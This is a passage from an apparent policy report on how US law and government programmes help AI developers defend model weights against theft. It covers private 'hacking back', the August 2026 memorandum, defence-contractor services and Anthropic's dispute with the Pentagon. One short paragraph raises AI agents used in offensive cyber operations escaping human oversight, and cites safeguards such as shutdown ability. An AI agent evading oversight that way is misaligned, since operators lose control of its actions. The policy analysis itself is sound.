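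The developer should contact the FBI at the same time. On 30 November 2026, the bureau began a 90-day campaign called Countershift, urging organisations to get to know its staff before an attack and to report suspected intrusions promptly to a local field office or its online complaint centre. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, an FBI official said, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. A company loses valuable time if it waits until after a theft to find the right contact.

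Courts can authorise some measures that a company could not lawfully take alone. In 2013, Microsoft worked with the FBI and used a civil seizure warrant against a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that had been used to steal more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020, it got an emergency court order to disable the addresses of servers that controlled another botnet, TrickBot. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* reports that the operation, which Microsoft coordinated with the military's Cyber Command, eliminated 94 per cent of TrickBot's servers. In 2026, Google used court-approved seizures to remove dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, a large network that sold access to other people's internet connections.

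These successes are only partly relevant to stolen weights. A botnet is useless without a connection to its controllers, so cutting that connection damages the criminals' business, but stolen weights work on an offline computer. A US court order also doesn't bind a foreign hosting company that does no business in the United States. By the time police there search the server, the thief may have moved the file to a hard drive and cancelled the rental. A search could still identify the thief, which would help prosecutors and perhaps other victims, but it would not make the weights secret again.

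### The argument over striking back

Supporters of private counterattacks, or "hacking back", point out that current law leaves victims dependent on police who can't keep up. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* describes American law enforcement as under-resourced and overburdened. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an email company that has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw in the gang's software that the company could use to send victims the keys to unlock their data. The company could help those people immediately, but its employees could go to prison for doing so. Companies could lawfully act with a court's approval, but Steptoe argues that courts probably lack the speed and technical knowledge to approve effective operations.

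The main objection to hacking back is that the victim may attack the wrong computer. Capable attackers usually work through machines they have hijacked, including those of universities and ordinary businesses. Several customers may share one physical machine in a data centre, so disabling the attacker's part could also cut off another customer. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* adds that the original attacker may retaliate, and that each side may regard its next attack as self-defence.

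Even the government has faced retaliation. When the FBI and its partners moved against Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers flooded them with traffic and gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI, according to Raghavan and colleagues. A private company would not have that protection, and might start a conflict with a foreign state that only its own government could end.

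Congress has twice declined to adopt a limited right to strike back, according to Stener. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims who told the FBI first a defence against criminal charges for entering an attacker's computer to identify or monitor the attacker or interrupt the attack. It would not have let victims destroy other people's data, and innocent computer owners could still have sued them. Nor could it have protected anyone from prosecution in the country where the computer was located. Stener lists concerns about identifying attackers, foreign policy and immunity among the reasons the bills failed.

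The case for striking back seems weaker for AI developers than for ransomware victims. A hospital that gets the decryption keys from a gang's server can recover its records, but a developer that deletes one copy of a stolen model gains much less, because it can't find out whether there are others. Striking back would make more sense while the model is still being transferred, but the company can then legally cut the connection at its own end instead. The better argument for entering the server holding the copy is that a quick look might show who took the weights and where they went next, before the thief could remove the evidence. However, someone other than the company could do this.

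### The August 2026 memorandum

The Trump administration moved towards private involvement in stages. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, although National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was not asking companies to conduct offensive operations. Defense One (2026) reported in April that many federal contractors supported the effort but were unsure where defence ended and offence began.

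Trump gave a clearer answer on 12 August, when he signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It sets up a programme in which private American companies may enter foreign criminals' computers to gather information, or disrupt or destroy their systems. Cooper and Chertoff think the programme is closer to ordinary defence contracting than to a right for victims to hack back. They expect most participants to be established military and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialise in hacking.

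To join the programme, a company must pass government vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The National Coordination Center, part of Homeland Security, manages the programme under two directors, one from each department. The company must submit a proposal for each operation and get written approval before acting on the government's behalf and under its supervision. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. If the company hits an American system by mistake, it must stop and report the mistake at once.

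The departments may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract. *Trump signed memo to allow use of cyber tools*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the bond as compulsory, but the memorandum lets the departments decide whether to require it.

The legal basis is an exception in the hacking law for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has directly decided whether this exception protects a private company working for such an agency. Government control is therefore an important part of the design, because a contractor who goes beyond his written approval may lose the protection and be treated under the law like any other hacker.

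The programme can target only foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans. Trump's definition of a target excludes any formal part of another country's government, and any group that acts entirely on such a government's orders. The public text doesn't give a reason for this exclusion. The exclusion fits the programme's basis in law enforcement, since the military and the NSA have run many of the US operations that had other purposes. It also reduces the risk that a contractor will start a conflict between states.

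But the exclusion is narrow, because officials must presume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" connects it to a government in one of those two ways. A gang that takes some orders from a foreign intelligence service but also steals for itself would remain a permitted target. Cooper and Chertoff suspect that the presumption is meant for such proxies, whose links to a state are often hard to prove.

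In the example of the rented server, nobody knows on the first morning who took the weights, so officials could presume that the thief is a criminal and approve an operation against him. If the NSA then produced clear proof that he worked for a foreign intelligence service, the programme would no longer apply, so better intelligence about a state's involvement would limit what the programme could do. If the presumption were wrong, an American contractor would have broken into a foreign government's system on behalf of the United States, and that government would be unlikely to treat the break-in as a private matter.

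An AI developer is more likely to supply information to the programme than to carry out operations. Trump's memorandum allows participating companies to make commercial agreements with other businesses and use those businesses' records of attacks to propose targets. A developer could give a participating company the address of an attacker's server and let that company apply for permission to break into it. The memorandum creates no new legal protection for businesses that supply information.

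Developers might also supply the tools. Just Security points out that the memorandum does not rule out operations by AI agents, and recommends that officials test such agents on realistic simulated networks and ensure an operator can shut them down. These precautions seem modest after the Hugging Face break-in. Cooper and Chertoff add a legal reason for caution: an agent that escapes human oversight is by definition no longer under government supervision.

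Companies that take part would still face legal risks. *License to Hack* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the memorandum does not protect them from civil suits for damage to third parties, and that a criminal trial could force them to reveal their tools and staff. Companies might also break state or foreign hacking laws. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, October 2026) raises the same doubt about legal protection.

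The two directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved payment or legal protection for companies. In late November, Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* still described companies as sceptical about their legal protection. The directors must send the White House a first report on the programme by 8 February 2027. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, considers the memorandum an important signal to adversaries but thinks much depends on how officials carry it out and how much risk companies will accept.

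### Section 613 of the Senate's intelligence bill

Section 613 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would bar intelligence agencies from giving "intelligence or support" to private offensive cyber operations, with two exceptions. An agency could help if the company was acting on the agency's behalf and under its supervision, or if the president had otherwise authorised the company to conduct the operation. Senator Tom Cotton reported the bill on 20 May, almost three months before Trump signed his memorandum.

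Operations under the August programme might qualify through presidential authorisation, although the directors rather than the president approve each one. A developer that struck back on its own would not qualify. The NSA could still tell the developer which server had received its weights so that the developer could block the address, but not so that it could attack the server. An agency might therefore want to know how a company intended to use a warning before giving one.

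The committee's definition of an offensive operation may be wider than it intended. It covers any activity in cyberspace, including preparation, that "affects" a computer or network the company neither owns nor lawfully operates. That includes hacking back, but read literally it could also include a company seizing a criminal's web domain with a judge's permission. Intelligence agencies might then hesitate to help with operations like Microsoft's against TrickBot, because a court order is not one of the two exceptions. A sentence exempting court-approved operations would remove the doubt.

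The committee reported the bill and it went onto the Senate's calendar, so the Senate can debate it, but it isn't law. Both houses must pass the same text before the president can sign it. Congress enacted the previous year's intelligence bill as part of a much larger defence act, so negotiators could still change or drop section 613.

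## How does the government already help defence contractors?

Companies that work for the Department of Defense must protect the department's information under their contracts, and they can get free help from government agencies, most of it optional. The department pays for this help because sensitive military information, such as the drawings for a missile part, is often stored on the computers of private companies, some with only a handful of staff. AI developers also hold things that foreign states want, but most of these don't belong to the department, which limits how much of the arrangement applies to them.

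### Free services from the NSA

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers defence contractors four services. The first is a filter that blocks known malicious websites. When someone clicks a link, the computer looks up the website's numerical address before connecting. The filter checks each lookup against commercial warnings and the NSA's own knowledge, according to *DIB Support and Resources* from the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3). This can keep an employee away from a fake login page and stop malicious software already inside the network from contacting whoever controls it.

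The NSA will also scan a company's internet-facing systems as an attacker would, and send back a list of weaknesses ranked by urgency. Companies with their own security analysts can join a secure channel where the agency shares non-public threat intelligence and answers questions about it. The fourth service is an AI-powered tool that lets small businesses test their internal networks by attacking them. It can imitate an outside hacker or a malicious insider, with or without a password, and show which files that person could reach.

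A company qualifies if it has an active contract or subcontract with the department, or access to non-public department information, according to the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. Enrolment sometimes takes less than 30 minutes. The company can choose a single service, and it doesn't have to report break-ins to the NSA, though its contract may require it to report them elsewhere. In return, the NSA receives the records of web lookups and analyses them to learn how foreign states are targeting contractors.

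SecurityWeek reported that enrolment grew by 400 per cent in 2023 and passed 600 organisations. The NSA has said that the filter handles 70 million lookups a day and has blocked billions of malicious ones. These numbers measure activity more than protection, because one infected computer can look up the same bad address thousands of times. The agency also says its intelligence channel has exposed and fixed active break-in attempts by foreign states. This is closer to evidence of protection, but the agency gives no count and no comparison with contractors that didn't enrol.

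The services would help an AI developer mainly against network intrusion. A filter for malicious sites would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, who uploaded Google's files to a personal account. A large developer can buy filters and scans from commercial firms, but it can't get the NSA's intelligence about particular attackers elsewhere.

### The Cyber Crime Center's sharing programme

The Cyber Crime Center runs a voluntary programme in which contractors and the government exchange information about attacks. It began in 2008 with 16 companies, according to ExecutiveGov, and now has more than 1,300.

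If a company that makes aircraft parts finds unfamiliar software on one of its servers, it can send the software to the center, which analyses it for free and returns a report. The analysts might recognise the software from an attack on another contractor, or from classified reporting that the government has rewritten for wider use. They then warn the other members without naming the company that found it. Terry Kalka, who directs the programme, thinks this anonymity has built trust. That seems plausible, since a contractor may not want its customers or competitors to know that someone broke in.

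Kalka's 2026 slides, *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, give totals of 1,260 threat reports and similar products and 131,000 technical signs of attack for the 2025 fiscal year. The center also analyses records from more than 350 of its members' firewalls and automatically blocks about 46,000 threats a month. Kalka says that 95 per cent of the center's threat data is not commercially available. To judge the data's value, members would also need to know how often it was correct and how often it arrived in time.

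Under a related scheme, vetted outside researchers look for flaws in contractors' public systems. Contractors can take part without joining the sharing programme. In 2025 the researchers reported 231 flaws and contractors fixed 128. The center's claim that this saved about $1.3 billion is weak. The center seems to have multiplied 128 by $10.22 million, IBM's figure for the average cost of a data breach. This assumes that each flaw would otherwise have led to a separate breach of average cost, which is very unlikely.

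DC3's entry rules are stricter than the NSA's. Members need an active contract or subcontract and a computer system that handles controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by the government, such as many engineering drawings. They must use what they receive only for defence and keep it inside the programme. Host (2026) reports in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* that the only cost of joining is a few hundred dollars for an encrypted email certificate.

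### Warnings about recruitment

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency works with a smaller group of companies, those that hold classified information. Its officers brief them on what foreign intelligence services are looking for and how they approach staff. The companies must report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger abroad asking for technical data or a recruiter asking too many questions about an engineer's current project.

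A company can learn very little from one odd message, but if twenty companies report messages from the same sender, the agency can see a campaign and warn others. The agency also uses these reports to produce a regular public summary of the technologies foreign collectors are after. The numbers in the summary depend on what employees notice and choose to report, so an increase can come from better training as well as from more spying.

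This help addresses insider recruitment more directly than anything else contractors get. It is also the hardest for an AI developer to get, because it comes with classified work. A developer without such work can still report a recruitment attempt to the FBI, but it is not required to, and no officer has the regular job of briefing its staff.

### Incident reports and certification

Most Defense Department contracts require a company to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. The rule covers incidents that affect the department's sensitive information, a system that holds it, or the company's ability to carry out work the department has designated operationally critical. The company must also keep the affected disks and other media for 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. The Cyber Crime Center receives these reports and can use them to warn the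 voluntary programme's members.

Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information must also follow a long list of security requirements from NIST, the standards agency, covering areas such as passwords, access and monitoring. For years the department mostly accepted contractors' own claims that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to verify those claims. In its first phase, which began in November 2025, companies assess themselves. Under the second phase, due on 10 November 2026, many would have needed an outside assessor.

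The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026. On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessment from existing contracts and open tenders, as MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports. The self-assessments and the underlying NIST requirements remain. In October, a task force reviewing the programme outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Outside assessment was still on hold when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November.

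Cost was the main reason for the pause. The department cited government estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* gives a lower figure from the November hearing, where the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000. He and another witness blamed part of the cost on officials who mark too much information as sensitive, or mark it unclearly, so companies end up protecting whole sets of documents.

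This argument hardly applies to the leading AI developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so even $593,800 would be a trivial expense. Strict security could still cost a developer far more than that by slowing its research.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also questioned whether certification works, saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment describes a company only at one point in time. The department had imposed its requirements for years, but its request for comments, summarised by Holland & Knight (2026), still asked which requirements protect information best in practice and whether self-assessments improve security at all.

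Contractors have a poor record of assessing their own security. The department's Inspector General audited contractors' networks in 2019 and found that they did not consistently use required protections, including strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login. On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced that two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed the government while knowingly failing to meet its security requirements. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) says the alleged failings went back to 2018 and included missing security plans and inaccurate self-assessments. The government did not allege that anyone had broken in, and a settlement is not a court finding. But if the allegations are right, two companies supplying the Army and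 the Missile Defense Agency fell short of security requirements for more than six years.

*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys in which contractors were more confident of their compliance than their evidence justified. The surveys came from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which have a reason to find a problem because they sell products or services that help contractors comply. The Cyber AB, which oversees the outside assessors, has a similar interest in arguing that nothing can replace outside assessment. Its argument still seems right, because a company that misunderstands a requirement will probably also misjudge whether it has met it.

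### Facility clearances and insider-threat programmes

Companies that need classified information for their work must follow a second set of rules, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, which has the force of law. Such a company needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the company needs access for a particular piece of work. The company's senior manager and certain other leaders need individual clearances, as does every employee who will handle the information.

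The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also checks who owns and influences the company. The company must disclose foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If a foreign interest could influence decisions about classified work, the agency can require protective measures. For a minor shareholding, a formal board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters may be enough. If the company has a foreign owner, the agency may insist that the company appoint agency-approved American directors, or that the owner hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens. These checks could matter to AI developers, which have raised very large sums from investors around the world.

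Every company with a facility clearance must also run an insider-threat programme. It must name a senior official with a clearance to take charge of the programme. It must collect and compare warning signs from different parts of the business, such as personnel, building security and the computer network. Employees with clearances need training on insider threats before they get access to classified information and again every year. The company must monitor what users do on its classified computers.

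A good insider-threat programme would have made one official responsible for comparing Ding's badge records with his other activity. But the compulsory rules cover classified systems and people with clearances, and Ding took unclassified commercial files. A developer can run such a programme across its whole business, but a contract for classified work would not require it to.

### Which parts of an AI developer do the rules reach?

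In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It has since cancelled Anthropic's military contracts, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on Al Jazeera. The other three appear to remain suppliers. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has long been a large defence contractor.

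Most of the duties apply only to systems that handle the department's information, so a contract doesn't bring a developer's whole business under the rules. If a developer runs a separate service for military users and their documents pass through it, that service has to meet the department's requirements. The computers that train the developer's commercial models normally contain none of this information.

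| Part of the business | Reporting and NIST requirements | Facility-clearance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial chatbot | Normally no | No |
| Computers that train commercial models | Normally no | No |
| Service that holds sensitive but unclassified military data | Yes, or similar rules for cloud services | No |
| Staff, rooms and computers used for classified work | Separate rules for classified systems | Yes |

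The rules could cover more of a developer's computers if it mixed the two kinds of work. For example, if its engineers used sensitive military documents to adapt a model, the computers they used would probably be covered. But the reporting clause doesn't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, so a developer that sold the department only the subscription it sells to everyone might have none of these duties.

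This leaves a large gap, because the contractor system was built to protect the government's secrets, which don't include an AI developer's most valuable asset, its model weights. If a foreign state copied the weights of a developer's best commercial model from its training computers, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under the 72-hour rule, because the weights are its own property and the computers hold no military information. The developer might tell the government anyway.

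The NSA's help may extend beyond the systems that contractors have a duty to protect. Eligibility depends on having a defence contract, and the NSA's public conditions don't require the protected network to hold military data. On a plain reading, Google or OpenAI could use one defence contract to get NSA services for much of its business. It is less clear whether they could use the Cyber Crime Center's programme this way, because a member must run a system that handles controlled unclassified information. A proposed intelligence-sharing pilot for AI developers would be a separate route to government help.

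Congress has started to close the gap through purchasing rules. Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for buying certain AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A military version of a model usually starts from the same training as the commercial version, so a thief who steals the commercial weights may learn a good deal about the military one. The requirements would reach the computers that current rules miss if developers had to protect a model from the start of its training, but would change little if they covered only the finished military service. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting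 by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's case shows how a developer can lose access to this help for reasons that have little to do with foreign spies. The company let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 26 February Anthropic refused such a term. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

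The department relied on two laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on the designation under each. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law. She found that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the department's risk assessment misunderstood the technology, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

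The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the Washington court required no hostile intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They thought it was enough that the company trains restrictions into Claude that could stop it from doing what the department wants. They also accepted that the department had skipped the notice procedures required by law, but held that this did not change the outcome.

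On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. That is a reasonable guess, though three cases is a small sample. The designation stands for now. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, repeated that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

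Without an active defence contract, Anthropic fails the first of the NSA's two tests for its free services. It could pass the second only if it still had access to non-public department information, which seems unlikely now that the department is removing its products. It also fails the Cyber Crime Center's test. Becoming a subcontractor would be difficult because the department can forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for it, though they have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. If Anthropic has a facility clearance, it would need another sponsor with classified work for it in order to keep the clearance, since companies normally keep one only while they need it.

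The designation still allows some kinds of cooperation. It covers work for the Defense Department, so other agencies may still deal with Anthropic, and it restricts buying and using the company's products, not warning it about an attack. The partnerships under NSPM-11 don't require a defence contract. The government also remains interested in what Anthropic makes. In May, Michael called its Mythos model, which is good at finding security flaws, "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

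But the Secretary of War is one of the officials in charge of the NSPM-11 partnerships, and his department includes the NSA. Officials could reasonably decide that Anthropic's terms of service make it a bad supplier and still want to keep China from stealing its models. The existing contractor programmes make it hard to do both, because a company that loses its contracts also loses its eligibility for help, however much foreign intelligence services want its technology.

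## How does the government help critical infrastructure operators?

Most water companies, hospitals and power stations have no defence contract, but the government helps protect them from hackers because so many people depend on them. Officials call these services critical infrastructure, which means systems whose failure would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. Much of the help is free and voluntary, and a company can qualify for it without selling anything to the government, because eligibility depends on what the company does. This arrangement would suit a developer like Anthropic, which has lost its defence contracts. Some sectors, such as electricity and nuclear power, also have compulsory security rules.

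### Sectors, lead agencies and sharing centres

The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, finance, health care, communications and information technology. Each has at least one lead agency, usually a department that already knows the industry. The Energy Department leads for electricity, oil and gas, the Treasury for banks, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that CISA leads eight sectors itself, and information technology is one of them. Senior officials from the lead agencies meet in a council that is supposed to stop their work from overlapping, according to CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024).

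Most sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which companies in the industry usually run and pay for. A member that finds an intruder can report the technical signs of the intrusion to the ISAC, which passes them to the other members, often without naming the victim. If hackers found a way into a common type of pump controller, CISA might write the technical warning, the Environmental Protection Agency would know which kinds of waterworks use the controller, and the water industry's ISAC could email the warning to the people who must fix the problem.

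An information-sharing centre that relies on federal money can lose it. The federal government stopped funding the centre for state and local governments, and the centre then lost members. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner announced a bill to restore the funding at $50 million a year (Edwards, 2026, *Senate Bill Seeks to Restore Funding for Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

### Scanning, warnings and clearances

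CISA's most widely used service is probably its free scanning. A company gives CISA a list of its internet addresses, and CISA checks them for known weaknesses and sends a weekly report. By August 2024 nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations had enrolled. The service resembles the NSA's scans for defence contractors, but a company doesn't need a defence contract to use it. CISA can also advise a company during a break-in, and sometimes sends its own specialists.

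In 2021 CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which its staff and technology companies share information about hacking campaigns and plan joint responses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the collaborative has run exercises in which participants talk through an imagined attack on AI systems. The collaborative has also published a guide to sharing information about such attacks.

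FBI agents often discover hacking victims while investigating the attacker. For example, they might seize a server and find files from twenty companies, most of which don't know that anyone broke in. The agents then warn the companies. Victims don't have to enrol in a program or belong to a particular sector, so an AI developer could get such a warning today.

These warnings don't always work. In 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to warn that hackers were in its network, but the technician who took the call wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. The hackers stayed for months. In 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General found that the FBI's records of its warnings were incomplete and unreliable, and some victims complained that warnings came too late or had too little detail to act on. The FBI's Countershift campaign is partly an attempt to introduce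 the FBI to organizations before it has to warn them.

Some warnings depend on classified information, so the Department of Homeland Security sponsors security clearances for selected people in private companies. A typical candidate is the head of security at a pipeline company. An official nominates the candidate, who must normally be an American citizen, and investigators do a background check. The company doesn't need a facility clearance, because the employee reads or hears the information in a government building. But the employee can't take the documents back to the office or discuss them with colleagues who have no clearance.

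### How the electricity programme works

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program gets round part of that problem by sending companies' data to people who can compare it with classified information. The Energy Department started the programme as a pilot, and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre took over managing it in 2014. The centre belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets compulsory rules for the power grid, but it does not share what utilities tell it with the NERC staff who enforce those rules.

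A participating utility installs a sensor where its business network meets the internet. The sensor records traffic in and out but doesn't block any. It encrypts the records and sends them to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department research centre. Analysts there compare the records with unclassified warnings about hackers and with classified intelligence.

Suppose an intelligence agency has secretly learned that a foreign service controls a server at a certain address, and a computer in a utility's billing department contacts that server. To the utility, this looks like one of millions of harmless connections. The laboratory's analysts can match it to the agency's list of suspicious addresses and alert the utility, which can then disconnect the computer and look for the intruder. The other participants get a version of the alert that doesn't name the victim. The utility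 never sees the full list or learns how the agency obtained it.

When the analysts learn of a new hostile address, they can also search the stored records to see whether any participant contacted it months earlier. They can compare records across utilities, so a pattern that means little at one company may stand out when it appears at several.

Participating utilities serve more than 75 per cent of electricity customers in the continental United States. Most of the country's roughly 3,000 utilities are outside the programme, but a few large utilities serve most of the customers. The cost seems modest. NERC's budgets have put it at roughly $10 million a year or less, and participants have paid most of this.

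The programme's results are much harder to judge, because neither the Energy Department nor NERC appears to have published a count of the break-ins it detected or a comparison with utilities that don't take part. A count might reveal which foreign operations the government can see, which is a reason not to publish one, but without it outsiders can't tell how many attacks the programme has stopped. Large utilities have continued to pay for the regular reports that participants receive, which suggests that they find them useful.

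AI developers could adopt the same design and easily afford it. It would help mainly against network intrusion by a state that American intelligence already watches, and very little against insiders. A developer's traffic also includes millions of customers' private questions, so the sensors would have to exclude those questions or cover only the company's internal systems. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, analysts would also gain less from comparing them than they do from comparing utilities.

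### Is AI a critical infrastructure sector?

AI was not one of the 16 sectors in August 2026, and no president appears to have added it since. It therefore has no lead agency of its own. That month Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed a new sector covering model weights, AI companies, data centres and chips, with CISA in charge. They argued that many other sectors now depend on a few models, so one attack could spread across several sectors. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA was the natural choice because it already coordinates across industries.

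Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to eventually treat the most capable models as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who leads. Other industries, including space and cloud computing, have asked for the same status.

The existing information technology sector may matter more than the proposal suggests. CISA could probably treat Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as part of it without a presidential decision, because Google is already an information technology company and the other two sell software services to businesses. The table shows the government help available to them now.

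| Help | Open to an AI developer? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's scanning | Probably, as an information technology company | Weaknesses visible from the internet |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Yes; leading developers already work with it | Hacking campaigns; joint planning |
| FBI warnings | Yes, like any other victim | Break-ins that agents discover |
| Private-sector clearances | Possibly, if an official nominates someone | Classified briefings |
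| Information technology sharing centre | Yes, if the centre accepts it as a member | Attacks seen by other technology companies |
| Electricity programme | No | Traffic at participating energy companies |

Designation as critical infrastructure would mainly change how much attention a developer gets from agencies. Johnson reports that designation influences how agencies divide their limited resources, and lists incident response and tailored, real-time threat intelligence among the benefits. These services are the most likely to run short when many companies want them at once. A lead agency would also have an official whose regular job was to know the developers.

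Designation as critical infrastructure would not keep a determined state out. Communications has been a designated sector for years, with a lead agency and an information-sharing centre, but Chinese state-linked hackers still infiltrated American telecommunications networks in the Salt Typhoon campaign (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*).

### What became of the AI sharing centre?

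The AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre led by Homeland Security. The centre would mainly have served infrastructure operators, but it could also have given AI developers a regular channel to the government. A bipartisan group of senators had suggested such a centre in 2024.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, said the AI information-sharing centre was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. He wanted to avoid copying what companies had already built, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have announced a launch since.

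The existing organisations were not enthusiastic about the plan. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, titled its response *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, told Congress in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The House published his statement together with the *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), from Google. Both organisations run their own sharing channels and have an interest in avoiding a rival, but they are probably right that trust takes time to build.

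The forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, security flaws and worrying abilities in the most advanced models. If one member found that a fake recruitment firm was writing to its engineers, it could warn the other five. But the agreement doesn't give members access to government intelligence, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, is not a member. CSET has suggested that the national security agencies could also use the forum as a point of contact with its members.

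The government started an AI clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of Defense manage it. Capable AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, so government and industry engineers check the reports, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the aim is partly to stop several teams from wasting effort on the same flaw. AI developers can take part voluntarily (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*).

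Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, is only a partial substitute for the sharing centre. An AI developer would benefit if Gold Eagle fixed a flaw in software the developer uses, but the clearinghouse's published functions don't include warnings about foreign spies, fake job applicants or attempts to recruit staff.

### CISA's lost staff

CISA needs staff to provide its services, and about 1,000 of them left in the first half of 2025 through buyouts, early retirement and dismissals. The administration said it was returning CISA to its core work and accused the agency of helping to censor Americans through its work on misinformation. In its 2026 budget request, it proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. By January 2026 CISA had 2,389 employees, already fewer than the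 administration had proposed.

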